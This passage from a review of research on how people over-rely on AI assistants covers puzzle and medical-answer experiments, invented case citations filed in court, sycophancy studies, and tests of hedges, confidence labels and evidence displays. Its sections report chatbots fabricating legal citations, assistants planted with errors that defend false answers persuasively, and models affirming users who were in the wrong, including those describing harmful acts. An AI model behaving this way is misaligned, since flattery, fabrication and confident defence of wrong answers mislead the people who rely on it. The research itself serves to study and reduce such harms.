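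| Share of the assistant's answers that are wrong | Wrong answers adopted per 100 consultations | Puzzles solved with the assistant available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 | 51% |
| 20% | 16 | 63% |
| 5% | 4 | 69% |

The middle column is 79.8% of the error rate. The last column averages the 71.0% and 31.5% accuracy figures, weighted by how often the assistant is right and wrong. For comparison, people without an assistant solved 46%. On these assumptions, the assistant would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before having it available made people less accurate. (An error rate of one in five is about what Claude Opus 5.5 shows in its definite answers to hard factual questions.)

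Deferring to an assistant is reasonable when it is right more often than the user on that kind of question and the errors that checking would prevent don't justify the effort. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is statistically better. Their participants didn't know that hidden instructions had made the assistant unreliable, and following a chatbot on a short arithmetic puzzle would normally have been sensible. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also did better by accepting the model's answer than by overruling it, even though the model was right only about half the time.

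This defence is weaker for the paid group in the third experiment. Following the assistant without checking was a poor strategy for them, because they could solve 64% of the puzzles alone and the assistant was right on about 50%. They could also see their results after each puzzle.

People are also unlikely to keep catching a fifth of the errors as errors become rarer. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, about 70% of people who ask it seven questions will get no wrong answers, so they would have no reason from experience to start checking. Checking would also be less rewarding, because they would need to check 20 answers on average to find one error.

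The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Anyone can check the 10-cent answer by adding up the prices, which come to $1.20. A stronger model would get that puzzle right, and a larger share of its mistakes would be on questions that users can't check so easily.

Still, a more accurate model would leave a typical user with far fewer errors, even if the user became completely uncritical. If people followed every wrong answer from an assistant with a 5% error rate, they would adopt 5 errors per 100 consultations instead of 4, compared with 40 in the experiment.

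### Medical answers

The stakes are higher in medicine, where readers often cannot check an answer. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

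They ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the second, participants didn't know who had written the replies and imagined that they were the patient:

| Source of the reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

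The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' replies on any measure. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate medical text too much and might act on harmful advice.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Physicians' verdicts on each answer scored 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no", and answers with a total of 9 or less went into the low-accuracy group. Three "maybes" and a "yes" make 9, so an answer could end up in that group without any physician calling it wrong. Physicians were also harsher when they knew that a model had written an answer. Six other physicians, who rated the replies without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the model's answers and the doctors'. Participants who rated the two about equally therefore agreed with these six physicians.

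Comparing ratings of the model's better and worse answers is more informative. Participants rated the worse answers only 0.2 points less trustworthy on a five-point scale, which suggests the same weak ability to tell good answers from bad that Steyvers and colleagues found. But the participants had no symptoms of their own and read single replies from a model that is now very old. An Oxford trial is closer to real use because people worked through medical scenarios in conversation with chatbots.

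### What over-reliant users do

Over-reliance may also show in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a version of GPT-4 that gave them planted errors. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine.

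The researchers cut the recordings into short stretches, used software to group similar ones, and compared the groups with how far the planted errors had affected people's final work. Several habits stood out:

- **Pasting:** In the trip task, the more over-reliant users often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. The less reliant ones did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
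- **Reading the task first:** Some people in the article and trip tasks began by reading through the task page. This habit never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
- **Going back for each step:** In the ranking task, some over-reliant users switched between the chat and the task three or four times in ten seconds, taking one ranking at a time. Less reliant users read the chat's reply and then did the ranking by themselves.

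Some over-reliant users did have doubts. Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time and then wrote follow-up questions to the chat. Participants' questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" The assistant had instructions to defend its false ranking with plausible reasons, and one person reported that it "convinced me". Asking the assistant to justify itself was no protection here, whereas a search might have been. (In ordinary use the opposite problem is common, because of sycophancy: an assistant may drop a correct answer when the user objects.)

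These are correlations, and some rest on very few people. The pattern of going back for each ranking, for instance, came from a group of seven. The time limit may have caused much of the hasty pasting. The researchers also told participants to use the assistant and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take part seriously. A person who pastes quickly from a reliable assistant may also just be working efficiently.

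People who work with an assistant can also overestimate how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, but None the Wiser* (2026), a team led from Aalto University in Finland had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. ChatGPT did help, so the results don't show that people were wrong to use it, but people who think they got nearly everything right have little reason to check their answers.

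### Invented cases in court

People also act on invented text when mistakes have real consequences. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 decisions, and it has grown since.

A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and risks a fine or professional discipline for filing a false one. Some lawyers still don't check. This fits Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which a reward for accuracy reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

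But the database can't show how common the problem is. Nobody knows how many filings drew on a chatbot and contained no false citations, so the error rate can't be calculated. The count also misses errors that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Invented cases are fairly easy to expose because nobody can find them, whereas a misleading summary of a real case is more likely to go unnoticed. An increase in the count could mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, that more of them use chatbots or that courts are checking more carefully.

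### Distrust and under-reliance

Surveys seem to show that people believe generated answers less than they should. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 51% didn't use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. That means about 23% of all adults avoid chatbots largely because they doubt their accuracy, though lack of interest and worries about personal data were more common major reasons.

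Experts can also distrust generated answers. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which replies came from a model rated them significantly less accurate and less complete than the doctors' replies. The difference disappeared when physicians didn't know the source.

This is compatible with the high follow rates in the experiments, partly because a follow rate covers only people who chose to consult the assistant, and people who trust AI more consult it more often. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they scored lower than the others on a trust questionnaire.

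A person can also distrust generated answers in general and still believe a particular one too readily. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help someone decide whether the paragraph on the screen contains one, and checking takes effort. Attitudes and use are only loosely connected. Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%. Since 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, at least a fifth of those who don't use chatbots must read generated answers anyway.

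How much people lose by refusing to use an assistant depends on how good it is. In the second experiment, with no time limit, people who rarely or never opened the chat solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who used it at least twice solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%, so the people who abstained did no worse overall. If the assistant had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the users would have solved about 77%. The two groups scored alike on a short intelligence test, so most of that 25-point difference would come from not using the assistant.

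## What makes generated text seem trustworthy?

Readers who can't check a generated answer have to judge it by features they can see, such as its length, tone and links. A feature is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones include a worked example. A reader who gave an answer even odds of being right should become 67% confident on seeing an example (80 / 120). If every answer included one, the reader's confidence should stay at 50%.

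Fluency and length both reassure readers, but by this standard they are close to worthless.

### Explanations and contradictions

An explanation ought to help, because it gives the reader something to examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer, which was right half of the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

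| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and three links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The important result is how each feature changes the figures in that row.

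Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong and gave no links, 65% of people had one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

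A language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as well as a right one. To prepare the experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a tidy paragraph each time. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and about half of them took its explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, though nobody can confirm that from the text alone.

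Asking the assistant again may not help much either. When people in the smaller study revisited the same questions with follow-up prompts, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answer in only 3. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

Contradictions are more informative. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. A contradiction was therefore a strong sign of error, but most people missed it or ignored it. (The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may also have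 been easier to get right.)

The lack of a contradiction is much weaker evidence than a contradiction. Twelve right explanations and nine wrong ones were consistent, so a reader who started at 50% should have become only 57% confident (12 / 21) that a consistent explanation was right. Contradictions are also accidental, unlike deliberate expressions of uncertainty, so better models may produce fewer of them and leave readers with errors that are consistent.

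### Links that nobody opens

Links had a better effect than explanations. They cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The rise wasn't significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. Adding an explanation brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit.

Explanations may still be worth keeping in an assistant that is usually right. When Theta was right half of the time, people gave the correct answer in 52.6% of cases with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, the figures would be about 71% and 77%. The explanation would lead people to accept more of the errors but also stop them from rejecting many good answers.

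Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, yet when Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than this comparison suggests.

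Links can reassure readers even if they don't open them. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for having no links.

Readers can reasonably take a scholar's citations as a sign of honesty without checking them, because anyone could look up the cited pages and a false citation could ruin the scholar's reputation. Software can attach links to a text without that risk, whether or not the text draws on them. Kim and colleagues, for example, took links from Perplexity AI, an assistant built for web search, and added them to paragraphs written by ChatGPT. The paragraphs hadn't come from the pages they appeared to cite, and participants had no way to see this.

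How well a link indicates accuracy depends on the system. Chatbots used to invent many references, but the newest models hardly ever do, according to a Stanford University retest described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. That makes links more useful, but readers learn less from seeing that a page exists. A real page can fail to support the sentence that cites it, and only someone who reads the page will notice.

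### Agreement with the user

People also trust an assistant more when it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models affirm what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Actions affirmed by people | Actions affirmed by models (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
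| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | no figure given | 47% |

The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. On requests for advice, the rates were 87% for models and 39% for people, so models affirmed users more than twice as often.

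The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so 47% of those is about a tenth of the full set. Leaving out neutral replies may not exaggerate the problem, though, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read such replies as approval.

A model's approval is some evidence that an action was acceptable, since the models affirmed ordinary actions more often than actions people had condemned. But someone in the wrong still has about an even chance of hearing that they are right.

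Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured what approval does. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how approval changed their ratings on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval:

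| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Trusted the adviser's ability | Would return for advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

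Approving replies also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read approving replies, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

In the imagined conflicts, people trusted the reply with the worse judgement more, at least by the Reddit community's standard. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

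A warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how much they wanted to make amends. Neither did saying that the reply came from an AI, even though people rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy than the supposed human. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This may partly explain why a chatbot's flattery is persuasive, since people know that a friend has reasons to be kind but may expect a machine to be impartial.

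### The commercial incentive

Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences reward companies for making models agreeable. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and developers use such ratings to train models. Users also return to assistants they like, so a company that makes its model more critical could lose customers to a rival with a more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release.

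The experiments measured what people said they would do after one session, not whether they returned. Companies also face pressure in the other direction, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that users found too flattering. But the Stanford retest, which checked 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 known quirks, fits the argument. Губайловский reports that nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy had become stronger. Users have reason to complain when they discover an invented reference, but many enjoy being agreed with.

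*Science*, which published the paper, printed a critical letter and a reply in July 2026. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes from both. In the letter, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that online commenters and experts may be a poor standard of comparison, because people flatter each other in real life too. Meng added that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

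Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human standard could be right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often expect AI to be neutral in this way. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether friends' judgements would have differed more or less from the models' judgements.

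Meng's point about the comparison weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other. The point about empathy is harder to answer. A developer could try to combine honest disagreement with a friendly tone, but that might not win back users who miss the approval. In the experiment that varied tone, warmth didn't significantly raise people's ratings of quality or their wish to return.

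### Warmth in factual answers

A friendly tone may matter more when people want facts. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that answered three of them correctly. About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to say more. Everyone could also search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

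Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (the odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing). It had no significant effect on whether they questioned the chatbot further, opened ordinary websites or consulted other AI tools. It also didn't significantly change their accuracy. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

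In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth multiplied the estimated odds of agreement by 2.1 for wrong answers (*p* = 0.030) and by 1.9 for right answers (*p* = 0.057). They stress that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the estimates are so close that warmth seems more likely to make people a little more inclined to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. One significant result among many tests is also only modest evidence that warmth has any effect on agreement.

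In this experiment, warmth carried no information about accuracy because the researchers added it to both right and wrong answers. In real products, warmth could be a sign of lower accuracy. Training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026).

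### What readers bring to the text

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked.

The next table shows how four traits and beliefs were related to getting the right answer. Each figure is the number by which the odds of a right answer are multiplied when a person scores one standard deviation higher, so figures above 1 mean better results:

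| Trait or belief | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Believing the question is hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.5 |

Trust and doubt both worked as blanket policies. Trusting people did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and people who thought a question too hard for the chatbot had the opposite pattern. Only knowledge of AI went with better results on wrong answers at no clear cost on right ones. Knowledgeable people didn't check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found. (The researchers measured trust and knowledge after the task, which could have influenced the ratings.)

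People who felt familiar with a subject were more likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because it matched something they half remembered. Real expertise should give more protection, since an expert can notice a false detail that others would miss. Research cited by Kim and colleagues suggests that superficial cues have more influence on people with little knowledge or time. Similarly, sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks, according to the title of a study listed in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026).

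Time and motivation matter because checking is slow. Participants in the experiment with Theta spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. People need a reason to spend the extra minute. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both pay and feedback, but in ordinary use an error often has no immediate consequence and nobody points it out.

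Without feedback, people rely on their experience with other tasks. One participant told Yazan and colleagues, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Frequent users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33), but this could also be because people who trust chatbots use them more.

Success at everyday tasks, such as writing emails, was a poor guide to how well a chatbot would answer the questions in this study. The researchers had first planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five new ones with traps. One asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname. French Guiana had more forest per person, but it is a French territory, not a country.

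## Do warnings, confidence displays and checking tools help?

Designers have tried to keep people from accepting AI-generated text too easily by using hedged wording, confidence scores, highlighted words, disclaimers, forced pauses and tools that show the evidence. A useful aid makes people accept fewer wrong answers while reducing their acceptance of right answers much less, or not at all. A drop in accepted wrong answers isn't enough to show that an aid is useful, because anything that makes people suspicious of every answer will have that effect.

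How much more depends on how often the assistant errs. Suppose an aid cuts acceptance of wrong answers by *g* percentage points and acceptance of right answers by *l* points, and a share *e* of all answers is wrong. Per 100 answers, people avoid *eg* errors and lose (1 − *e*)*l* good answers, so the aid reduces the total number of mistakes only if

$$e > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

An aid that raises users' accuracy by 15 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right improves accuracy overall only if more than 25% of answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the aid is worthwhile once more than about 3% are wrong. Most of the experiments below used an assistant that was wrong half of the time, which makes any aid that increases general suspicion look more helpful than it would with a more accurate assistant.

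### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a year before some of them ran the experiment with Theta. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, four right and four wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

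| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant.

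Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, so their results don't establish that the word "I" makes the difference. The gap in agreement between unhedged and hedged answers was larger with impersonal hedges (84.7% against 70.9%) than with first-person ones (79.5% against 73.4%). One possible explanation is that first-person hedges make people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. Participants more often attributed first-person hedges to the system's own limits, and they were less willing to use that system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.36 with impersonal hedges).

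An exploratory analysis split the results by whether the assistant was right. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0% and of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2%. By the formula above, adding such hedges at random would help on balance only if more than about 26% of answers were wrong. The threshold is about 43% for the impersonal hedge, which reduced acceptance of right answers by nearly 12 points.

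A real assistant could hedge more often when it is wrong, rather than at random. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time and puts a first-person hedge on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If people reacted as they did in this study, the hedges would prevent about 0.5 errors and lose about 0.3 good answers per 100 answers. The gain is small because people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge.

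The people without an assistant were the most accurate and the fastest, at 1.6 minutes per question against 2.1. Almost all of them searched the web, while only about a fifth of those with the unhedged assistant did. The unhedged assistant raised accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by 32 when it was wrong. On these figures, it would help overall if it was wrong on fewer than a quarter of the questions, so the result doesn't mean that people are better off without current assistants.

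### Confidence labels

A separate label can show confidence without changing the answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. Eight puzzles had high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice, seven had high confidence on wrong advice or low confidence on right advice, and the other five had a medium label.

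Advice with matching labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers. Advice with mismatched labels raised it by 2.

In Fregosi and colleagues' study, advice with a matching "high" label was always right and advice with a matching "low" label was always wrong. They call these labels well calibrated, but a calibrated system that is 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten, and no real system separates right answers from wrong ones so cleanly. The study also had no group that saw advice without labels, so it can't show whether adding labels helps. Matching and mismatched labels appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may account for some of the difference in results.

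The experiment does show how readily people follow confidence labels. Only 8 of the 15 high- and low-confidence labels matched the facts, barely better than chance, yet they still influenced participants' choices. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, they rejected it far more often than they accepted it. When the AI offered it with high confidence, they accepted it more often than not.

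Participants also rated confident advice more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the facts made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make its assistant sound sure than to make its labels accurate.

It is still unclear which format works best for a confidence display. Numbers are precise, but even researchers disagree about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence, which is one reason Fregosi and colleagues used labels. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people also differ widely in what they take words like "very confident" to mean.

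### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so one score for the whole of it may be too coarse. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a degree, answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four. All of them read the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

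- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- **Steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Words:** red shading on each word, darker where the model had given that word a lower probability.

Shading the words increased agreement with the assistant from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement with right answers rose by about 6 points, and agreement with wrong answers rose by 6 or 11 points, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates is used.

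Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading works as local reassurance. This is plausible because a few red words make the rest of the page look safe, even though a model can assign high confidence to every word in a false sentence. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of steps didn't change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened the assistant's links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group without a display. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere. But they searched about twice as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, while the group without a display showed no clear difference.

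The displays did not make people more accurate. The group without a display got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no significant differences in accuracy or time. Careful checking could also fail on questions this hard. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

The researchers deliberately left the model's scores uncorrected because a company could easily release them that way. Better scores might have led to better results. The displays also varied in design and in how they estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in results.

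### A plain disclaimer and two more elaborate aids

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each time, they gave an answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common.

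One group saw a fixed disclaimer under the advice that began "Remember to verify this information". In another group, red and pink highlights marked the words to which the model had given low probabilities. For the last group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. The table covers the law questions and only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

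| Aid | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often. All three aids reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. The highlights and the implied answer seem to have worked in large part by making people warier of advice in general, although the drops in acceptance of right advice weren't significant on their own.

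The disclaimer's success is surprising and may be a fluke. Its *p*-value was 0.04, and the study ran dozens of such comparisons without correcting for their number. The improvement didn't appear in the bean task, and none of the aids significantly changed how well people did in the end. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and the major chat products already carry such warnings.

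The trade-off is clearest in the bean task, where the implied answer left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. The extra arithmetic discouraged people from using the advice whatever its quality, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt.

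Highlighting seems to have had opposite effects in the two experiments. It raised agreement in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues but lowered acceptance in the one by Bo and colleagues. The designs differed in several ways. Bo and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer first, highlighted only the least likely words, and reminded participants what the colours meant. A display tested on one task may not work on another.

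People's confidence did not indicate when they were wrong, either. On the law questions, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after choosing correctly.

### Matching the aid to the user's trust

These aids are the same for every user, although some people accept too much of the AI's output and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead adapted the assistant's behaviour to each person's current level of trust. Each layperson answered 30 school science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 imaginary patients. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

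Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted their next decision. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Explanations usually make people accept more of everything, which is harmful for someone who already accepts too much but useful for someone who rejects good advice. In a test on science questions with a small open model, Llama 3.1, people with low trust rejected 44.4% of right answers instead of 65.1%. People with high trust accepted 42.4% of wrong answers instead of 56.4%. Accuracy at these moments of low or high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. (All of these figures come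 only from cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI.)

In the earlier experiments with a simulated AI, giving supporting explanations every time worked less well than giving them only when trust was low, and made the doctors less accurate. Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because they had to wait 15 seconds before responding to a supporting explanation. A 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Delaying the answer behind a false message that the AI was thinking did not help people with low trust.

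These are the most promising results of any aid here, but the groups had only 20 to 30 people, and the method needs information that a real assistant lacks. Chat users don't rate their trust after each reply, and the researchers couldn't infer it reliably from the interaction. Their best estimate had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ratings. Users also rarely get immediate feedback on whether an answer was right. Feedback, combined with pay, improved people's judgement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. High trust can also be justified. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, giving people reasons to doubt it whenever they trust it could do more harm than good.

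### Checking an answer against its source

Showing people the evidence should help them judge each answer on its merits. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and the third read a language model's explanation.

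The published figures give the share of details that people accepted (acceptance) and the share they judged correctly (accuracy). Together, these give the acceptance rates for right and wrong details. If *w* is the share of wrong details that people accepted, acceptance minus accuracy equals 0.3(2*w* − 1). For the group with explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.60.

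| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Wrong details accepted (derived) | Right details accepted (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 26% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 19% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 60% | 98% |

People who relied on the explanations missed most of the errors, even though finding errors was the purpose of the task. They made up for it in the overall score by accepting nearly all of the correct details, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might choose the explanations because they were fastest.

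With the paragraphs, people took over a quarter less time than with the full article and accepted no more errors. But they rejected more correct details, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. Irons and colleagues found that this under-reliance was mainly a problem with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy.

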